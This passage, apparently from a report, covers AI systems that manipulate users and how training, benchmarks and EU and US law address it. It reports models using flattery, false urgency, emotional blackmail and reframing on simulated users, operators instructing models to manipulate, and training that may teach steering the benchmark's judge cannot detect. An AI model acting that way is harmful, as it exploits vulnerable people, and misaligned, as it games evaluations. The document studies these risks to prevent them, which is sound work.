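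A simple way to hide the incentive is to train only for immediate results, so that the system isn't rewarded for changing someone's tastes in a way that raises clicks next week. This would stop a recommender from choosing the angrier news feed, which got fewer clicks on the first day and more on every later one. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Suppose clickbait has a 70% chance of a click today but loses the user's trust, so the chance falls to 40% on later days. Over ten days it gets 4.3 clicks on average, while an ordinary feed with a steady 50% chance gets 5. A system trained on all ten days' clicks would therefore choose the ordinary feed, but one trained only on the first day's would choose the clickbait.

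*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective method. It starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a video service, one route runs from the recommendation to the user's click, and then to the system's reward. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's tastes, then to next week's clicks, and then to the reward. Ordinary training credits the system with reward from both routes. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if recommendations had no effect on the user's tastes. The system can still use its knowledge of those tastes, but it gains nothing by changing them.

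This method reverses the result for the news feeds. The angrier feed got 5.8 clicks over ten days because it changed the user's tastes, while the balanced feed got 5. If the developer calculates clicks as though those tastes had stayed the same, the angrier feed has a 40% chance of a click each day and gets only 4 clicks, fewer than the balanced feed, so training no longer favors it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water, takes the short path and earns 10 points. With a path-specific objective, the developer calculates the reward as if the person were still in the way, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path for 1 point. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.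 Farquhar and colleagues think this is often desirable, because it lets an agent adapt to events it did not deliberately cause.

The method removes the reward for creating a weakness, but not for exploiting one that already exists. A lender's system trained this way would gain nothing by wearing Ana out. If she is already exhausted at one in the morning, though, it could still profit by offering her the loan then.

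A system can change people even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. In a simulation where users grew more interested in whatever a recommender showed them, path-specific training slowed the drift in their tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, as it did even when recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only when such side effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust, since people already face influence from many directions. But the articles that most interest someone with certain views might also radicalize them, and the system would recommend those articles because they are interesting.

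The developer also has to estimate how the user's tastes would have developed if the system had acted differently. Experiments alone generally can't show this beyond a single step, so the estimate depends on a simulation or further assumptions.

### Penalizing changes in what people want

Developers can instead try to remove the incentive by penalizing influence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* scores each item chosen by a simulated user against three sets of preferences: what the user wants at the time, what they wanted at the start, and what they would have wanted after using a recommender that picks at random. An ordinary system trains only on the first score, and a penalized system trains on the sum of all three.

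| Preferences used to score the items | Ordinary system | Penalized system |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's preferences at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalized system did better on the sum because it was trained to. Its engagement score, in the first row, fell by about 30%, which is more informative. The paper calls this drop slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would probably disagree.

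Both baselines have problems. Holding people to their initial preferences penalizes a system for helping them discover something new. Random recommendations are an imperfect approximation of life without a recommender, because people would still get non-random suggestions from friends, newspapers and advertisers. The path a person would have taken alone can also be a bad one. If a gambler's habit is getting worse on its own, a penalty for changing its course would discourage a chatbot from helping.

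A better baseline may not solve the problem, because people can disagree with their past and future selves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he came to believe them. If a system counts what Bob wants at each moment, it loses 100 points the first time it shows him a conspiracy theory and gains 100 each time after that, so it can soon score higher by converting him. If it counts only his initial wishes, it leaves him alone. But if Bob had started out as a believer, the same rule would lead the system to keep him a believer, and to pull him back if he began to doubt.

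The most cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues consider lets a system act only in ways that every possible version of Bob would find at least as good as having no system. Since the two Bobs want opposite things, the system can do nothing. They compared eight rules and found that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

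In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) question whether people have a fixed set of preferences to protect. They cite research showing that people form preferences partly by making choices, using tools and answering questions about what they want. They propose that developers govern how a system influences this process over time, and one of their conditions is that people endorse the resulting changes on reflection.

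### Rewarding judgments that people make later

Ratings given at the end of a conversation reward a chatbot for making people expect good results, whether or not they get them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings given after the result was known. Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so they had a language model simulate what the customer would buy and whether the product would meet their needs. They then used a simulated rating, made with knowledge of that outcome, as the reward. The simulation of the outcome must not depend on the chatbot's sales talk, or the chatbot could earn a better rating by misleading the simulator too.

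The researchers then had 200 people each use one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on these later ones. Each person was given a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. The usefulness score was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on price.

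| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. A company that watched only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, even though the first left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The experiment is the best evidence so far that a different training signal can protect real people from a misleading adviser. However, the researchers assigned the requirements, the stakes were low, and people learned within minutes whether a product was suitable. The consequences of a loan can take months to appear and are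 harder to simulate.

Having people rate a system later also works better when it has given them false beliefs than when it has changed what they want. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages her, and she ends up content with fast food. Training that rewards only her final judgment would reward this outcome. A system judged only at the end can first change what the person wants, which gives it more freedom to influence them than a system that has to satisfy them throughout.

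People can misremember their reasons, too. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 66% of the accounts people gave afterwards mentioned urgency as a reason for wanting help, compared with 20.3% of the reasons they gave at the time. Urgency had almost no relation to when they preferred help, while the effort a message required was the strongest predictor. The study concerned explanations of preferences and doesn't show that people misjudge how a purchase turned out. It is a reason to ask them about results instead of why they made a choice.

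Asking users for their judgment more than once may help. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends collecting one judgment in the moment and another after the consequences appear, because users reinterpret their earlier judgments as they learn more. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through a conversation about their values, then turns their answers into a reward. Such a conversation could help Ana work out what she wants from a financial adviser, but if a lender's chatbot led it, the lender could influence her answers.

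### What developers' rules say

The largest AI companies have also published rules or thresholds that concern manipulation. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a formal framework for how its models should behave. In the *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI also says that its models should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda.

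How much a rule protects someone depends on who can override it. Most of OpenAI's Model Spec consists of guidelines that users and app developers can change. Only OpenAI can change the platform rules, which rank above these guidelines. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes one platform rule as forbidding help with the targeted manipulation of political views. Some of OpenAI's other promises, such as openness about the important rules its models follow, apply only to its own consumer products, so they may not cover a lender's app that runs on an OpenAI model.

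Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. It favors rules where mistakes would be severe, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would create incentives for manipulation. Mowshowitz's commentary, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists being non-deceptive and non-manipulative among the document's standards of honesty. Judgment can handle a case that no rule covers, such as a new way of timing an offer, but Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

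*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The level is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in ways that could lead to severe harm. A model could therefore behave well in ordinary use and still reach this level. The company's tests of Gemini 3 Pro draw on its experiments with people, which it plans to extend to audio, video, images and AI agents.

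*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested how well 16 models from six companies follow their own developers' rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. These results show that a written rule against manipulation is weak evidence of how a model behaves. The averages don't show which model is safer, since each company wrote its own rules.

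### Testing models on simulated users

Experiments with people are slow, and researchers can't ethically try to harm participants, so many tests use a language model in the user's place. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 scenarios on topics such as shopping, life plans and emotional support. GPT-4o played users with assigned personalities and weaknesses, and each of 13 models advised them over four turns. A version of GPT-4o then scored the conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including flattery, false urgency and encouraging dependence. It also read the reasoning the models wrote before replying.

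Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest totals, all above 30 out of 150. They were also among the most capable models in the test, but GPT-5.4 was similarly capable and scored lower, so capability does not seem to make manipulation inevitable. No model flatly denied facts in any of the 13,000 conversations. The researchers suggest that ordinary safety training penalizes such blatant tactics, leaving models to use vaguer language or change how the user sees the problem. If so, safety training may have an effect similar to that of the filter in the booking task.

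Simulated users were much less able to keep their own judgment when the manipulation scores were higher. The correlation was about −0.89 across averages for each model and type of scenario. In Google DeepMind's experiments with people, however, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed people's minds or behavior. The experiments with people are better evidence, because a language model playing someone with a weakness may give in when it recognizes a manipulative tactic, whether or not the tactic would work on a real person with that weakness.

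Benchmarks like CogManip are useful for measuring how often a model tries to manipulate people, since even a failed attempt can wrong someone. But a low score doesn't mean a model has little influence, and training a model to lower its score might only teach it to steer people in ways the benchmark's judge can't recognize.

### When the operator wants exploitation

All of these methods assume that whoever trains the system wants it to treat people well. A company that runs a model in its own product may want the opposite. Yue and colleagues tested what such a company could do with instructions alone. They told two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4, to pursue goals such as steering the user to a particular option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. In DeepSeek-V3.2, encouragement of dependence rose by 0.70 points out of 10 and emotional blackmail by 0.36, and simulated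 users resisted less. When they told it to respect users' autonomy instead, the two scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither set of instructions much changed how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4's result suggests that a developer can make a model fairly resistant to a bad operator's instructions, but further training is harder to resist. In the simulated therapy experiment, a few rounds of rewards from exploitable users were enough to overcome a chatbot's safety training. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to train it for such a purpose or cut off a customer who breaks its rules, but it loses that control once it releases the model for anyone to download. A lender could then train a copy on data about which customers accept loans and at what hour, without using a filter, a penalty or customers' later regrets.

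## What the law forbids and requires

A lender that profits from its customers' weak moments has little reason to adopt safeguards unless a law requires them. European and American laws restrict particular practices, such as inferring that someone is ill, using a profile to choose advertisements, or manipulating a person into a harmful decision, but they don't forbid predicting people's choices in general. The European Union has the most detailed rules. In the United States, much of the recent legislation comes from the states.

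### Inferring facts about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Its definition of profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's economic situation, health, preferences or behavior. If a lender's software forecasts that Ana will accept a loan tonight, the lender is profiling her, even if the forecast is wrong. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that personal data can include opinions and assessments of someone. In 2022 it ruled that data from which a company could deduce a sensitive fact, such as sexual orientation, gets the same protection as the fact itself. California's privacy law also treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile.

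Under the GDPR, Ana can ask the lender for a copy of the data it holds about her. If she objects to profiling for direct marketing, the lender must stop. Her protection against automated decisions is narrower, because Article 22 restricts only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on her. *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that the GDPR's specific duty to tell people about automated decisions has the same limit.

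Automatically refusing a loan application is significant in this sense, while showing someone an advertisement usually isn't. But the effect could be significant for someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans, because they may sign up and fall further into debt. European regulators' 2018 guidelines on profiling give this example, which is much like Ana's case.

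Mühlhoff, the philosopher who proposed predictive privacy, and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the GDPR largely fails to cover the stage when a company builds a predictive model. If a company learns from its customers that people who shop at night are more often short of money, the GDPR applies when it collects their data and again when it uses the pattern to make a prediction about Ana. But the pattern describes no identifiable person, so the company can argue that it may sell or reuse the model freely. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to limit the purposes a trained model may serve. An insurer, for example, could not then use a model built for medical research to set premiums.

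European data protection authorities closed part of this gap in December 2024. They said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. That doesn't help Ana if the model has learned only the general pattern.

### Using a profile to choose what people see

The EU's Digital Services Act limits how online platforms use profiles. They may not choose advertisements by using sensitive data, such as health or religion, to profile people, or show advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are children. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easy to find on Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands, and to stop switching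 users back to the feed based on profiling.

These limits would do little to protect Ana. The law does not class being behind on the rent as sensitive data, so a platform could still use it to choose her advertisements. It is also unclear how far the Act covers chatbots, because it defines an online platform as a service that makes its users' information available to the public, and Ana's conversation is private.

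Utah took a more direct approach in a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. A company may not use what people type to decide whether to show them an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the user was distressed or that the advertisement did harm. The law doesn't cover general chatbots, so it would protect Ana only if she had confided in a chatbot designed for therapy.

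### Manipulating people

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some manipulation outright. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, the bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and authorities must assess each case individually. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
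- Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if there is also a material distortion of behavior and significant harm, but the system need not have impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

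According to guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, neither ban requires an intention to manipulate. A system can break the law by using manipulative techniques learned from its training data or from human feedback, a point for which the guidelines cite the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues. The guidelines make an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the company took appropriate precautions against significant harm. A company that trained its chatbot to get thumbs-up ratings and never checked how it got them would struggle to use this exception.

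The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, while Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation covers only hidden influence. Unlike their definition, both of the Act's bans exclude manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines give the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

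By contrast, a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires intent. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime, so it would not cover a lender that only wanted to sell more loans.

### Testing the loan offer

Suppose a lender's chatbot infers from Ana's messages that she is distressed and waits until one in the morning to show her a loan offer. She accepts and later complains to the authority that enforces the AI Act in her country. The table shows what the authority would have to establish.

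| Element | Evidence in Ana's case | How hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The company supplied or used an AI system | The chatbot itself | Easy |
| Manipulative technique | Records showing that signs of distress determined the timing | Easy with the lender's records, hard without them |
| Distorted behavior | Acceptance rates for offers made at different times | Feasible for customers as a group, hard for Ana alone |
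| Significant harm | The cost of the loan and what it did to her finances | Hard, unless the loan was ruinous |
| Listed vulnerability, for Article 5(1)(b) only | Her debts | Uncertain |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, this technique is almost certainly manipulative. Their examples of manipulation include a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions in order to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. It is harder to show that the lender's chatbot works this way. Ana saw one offer at one time, and she can't know when other customers saw theirs. If the lender has no records because its model responds to distress without recording it, the authority could run test conversations with and without signs of distress and compare when the offers arrive.

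To establish distortion, the authority only has to show that the timing was likely to change people's decisions, not that it changed Ana's. The guidelines follow consumer law on this point. Authorities normally consider the average person in the targeted group, but they can consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalized.

Suppose again that timing the offer raises acceptances from 4 in 100 to 5. If the timing puts nobody off, it caused one in five acceptances, so there is a 20% chance that it caused Ana's. That might satisfy an authority looking for a likely effect across many customers, but it would be weak evidence in a lawsuit where Ana had to show that the timing caused her own loss. The lender could also argue that changing one decision in 100 is only a "minor influence", which the guidelines exclude. They don't specify how large an effect has to be.

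The Act doesn't define significant harm either. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the people are. Suppose 10,000 customers each borrow €500 for a year because of the timing, and each pays €150 in interest. Together they pay €1.5 million, but the guidelines also require a significant effect on each individual. €150 might be significant to someone behind on the rent, though the lender could reply that the loan kept Ana in her home. A company therefore faces less legal risk if it takes a large sum in small amounts from many people than if it ruins a few.

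Article 5(1)(b) might be easier to apply, depending on which weakness the lender exploited. According to the guidelines, a specific economic situation can include over-indebtedness or temporary unemployment. They give the example of an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in dire financial trouble. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it, and exhaustion probably wouldn't count for the same reason. A lender that targeted Ana because of her debts would be closer to breaking this ban than one that targeted her because she was tired. Either lender might cite the guidelines' exception for lawful banking systems, but that covers systems designed to protect and support vulnerable customers.

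In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Tegan Cohen argued that the 2021 draft treated only certain groups as vulnerable, although machine learning can find weaknesses specific to one person. Lawmakers have since added manipulative techniques to Article 5(1)(a), which, according to the guidelines, can cover weaknesses not listed in Article 5(1)(b). This narrows the gap, but people with unlisted weaknesses still have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which carries the heavier burden of proof.

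### Enforcement and older laws

Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission reasons that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because these are the Act's highest fines. No regulator seems to have published a fine under either ban yet, so companies must rely mainly on the guidelines. These are not binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

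Older consumer laws may help Ana more, because they don't require significant harm. Under the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities can treat a sales practice as aggressive when a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgment. In the United States, a 2010 financial reform law forbids lenders from taking unreasonable advantage of customers' inability to protect their own interests when choosing a loan. Neither law mentions AI, but both apply whether the selling is done by software or by a person.

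An updated EU directive on consumer credit, which countries had to apply from November 20, 2026, provides a simpler remedy. Lenders must tell people when an offer is personalized using automated processing of their data. Borrowers have 14 days to withdraw from a loan without giving a reason, so Ana could reconsider after some sleep without proving anything about the chatbot. But she would have to return the money, which would be difficult if she had already spent it on rent.

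### Disclosure laws in American states

A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The seller must display, near the price, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The notice doesn't reveal which data the seller used or whether the customer is paying more than others. The law also exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy rules, so Ana's lender would probably not have to show it.

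Other state laws cover companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Another New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires these chatbots to tell users that they aren't human, both at the start and at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Their operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires a similar procedure, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human when a reasonable person might mistake it for one. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

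California lets people harmed by violations sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement there doesn't depend only on the state. None of these companion laws makes a chatbot disclose what it has inferred about the user or who is paying for its recommendations. In experiments, though, disclosing a chatbot's purpose worked better than disclosing only that it was an AI. An early version of the California bill would have restricted the unpredictable rewards that some apps use to keep people coming back, but legislators removed that restriction.

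### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on November 11, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every EU member country, and would add rules on manipulative design and personalization. The European Parliament and the member governments have not yet taken positions. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some violations that affect much of the EU.

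Article 10, the most useful part for Ana, would forbid any trader to design or operate an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but only for online platforms. A list of ten banned tricks would include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and the Commission could add to it. Timing an offer to someone's distress isn't obviously a feature of an interface, but a court might decide it is part of how the lender operates one.

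The articles on personalization are narrower. Article 12 would extend the existing limits on profiled advertising to traders in general. Article 13 would ban personalized prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a child or vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the option favored in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it.

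The requirement of reasonable certainty could favor companies with mediocre forecasts. Suppose a seller's software flags some customers as vulnerable and is right about 60% of them. Charging all of them more might be profitable, but the seller could say it wasn't reasonably certain that any particular customer was vulnerable. Under the proposal, traders don't have to process additional data to find out whether a customer is vulnerable.

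Critics also disagree about the proposal's description of vulnerability, which covers age, disability, credulity, and any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as group membership. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, is less satisfied, arguing in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch. Ana's overdue rent might be grave enough to meet the proposed test, but her tiredness alone probably would not.

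### A duty of loyalty

Some American scholars would base companies' legal duties on their relationship with users. Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold a lot of personal data as "information fiduciaries", with obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. US senators have introduced bills containing such a duty since 2018, but Congress has not passed one.

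A duty of loyalty would make Ana's case simpler, because she would not have to show that the timing changed her decision. She could argue instead that a chatbot she had confided in used her distress to serve a lender. The duty suits a general-purpose chatbot, which people consult for advice, better than the lender's own chatbot, because borrowers don't usually expect a lender to put their interests first.

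Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that such a duty would work for companies that depend on advertising. Directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a company that earns more when users stay longer or buy more has interests that conflict with its users' interests every day. Courts would have to decide which of these conflicts count as disloyalty. The duty would change little if they allowed every conflict that is normal for the business, and it would amount to a ban on much of advertising if they allowed none.

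### Free speech, innovation and vagueness

American courts could strike down limits on personalized advertising as restrictions on speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court overturned a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records to market drugs to those doctors without their consent. A ban on using Ana's distress to choose advertisements could face a similar challenge. The Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising, so a state could still ban a fake deadline. But if the loan offer is accurate in every detail, the state would have to justify restricting it because of when the lender made it.

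Disclosure rules have been easier to defend. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued over New York's pricing notice, arguing that it forced shops to display a misleading and alarming message. In October 2025 a federal judge dismissed the case, finding the notice factual and uncontroversial. The law is less settled on whether a chatbot's own words count as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

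Users have constitutional interests as well. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, argues that freedom of thought, which lawyers often treat as only a statement of principle, could help resolve disputes about compelled speech and protect people from AI that shapes their ideas as they form. Because nobody can eliminate AI manipulation entirely, Cheong proposes review boards like those that oversee research on people, and professional ethics rules for AI developers. A board could ask to see the plan for an experiment on offer timing before it began, whereas a regulator might not learn of the experiment until years later.

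Companies also object that new rules are unnecessary. Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU law already addressed these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025). They are partly right, since a regulator could use the 2005 directive against the timed loan offer. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but replies that such design has still spread because regulators need complex legal assessments to show that it is unfair. The Commission estimates that its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time.

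Concern for business has already weakened the proposal. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximizing features, such as autoplay, by default. It instead chose mainly to require an off switch, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, when companies made it tedious to refuse cookies and people blamed the law.

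The objection about vagueness applies most strongly to the AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* finds that the bans set a high threshold and include some highly subjective elements. One criterion in the guidelines, influence on how people form values and opinions, could be difficult to apply. A cautious company, unsure what is banned, might drop a helpful feature, such as suggesting a debt adviser to someone who seems distressed. A bolder company might carry on and wait to see whether anyone can prove significant harm.

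Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce, but also easier to avoid. Utah's rule specifies what a company may not do with a user's messages, but a company could escape it by offering the same service as a general chatbot. Lawmakers could extend the rule to all chatbots, but then a chatbot could not use a request for running shoes to choose a shoe advertisement. A narrower rule could forbid any company to use signs of distress or exhaustion to choose or time a commercial offer, without requiring proof of harm. Regulators would still have to find out what the software was responding to, so the rule would need to give them access to the company's records and the right to test its system.
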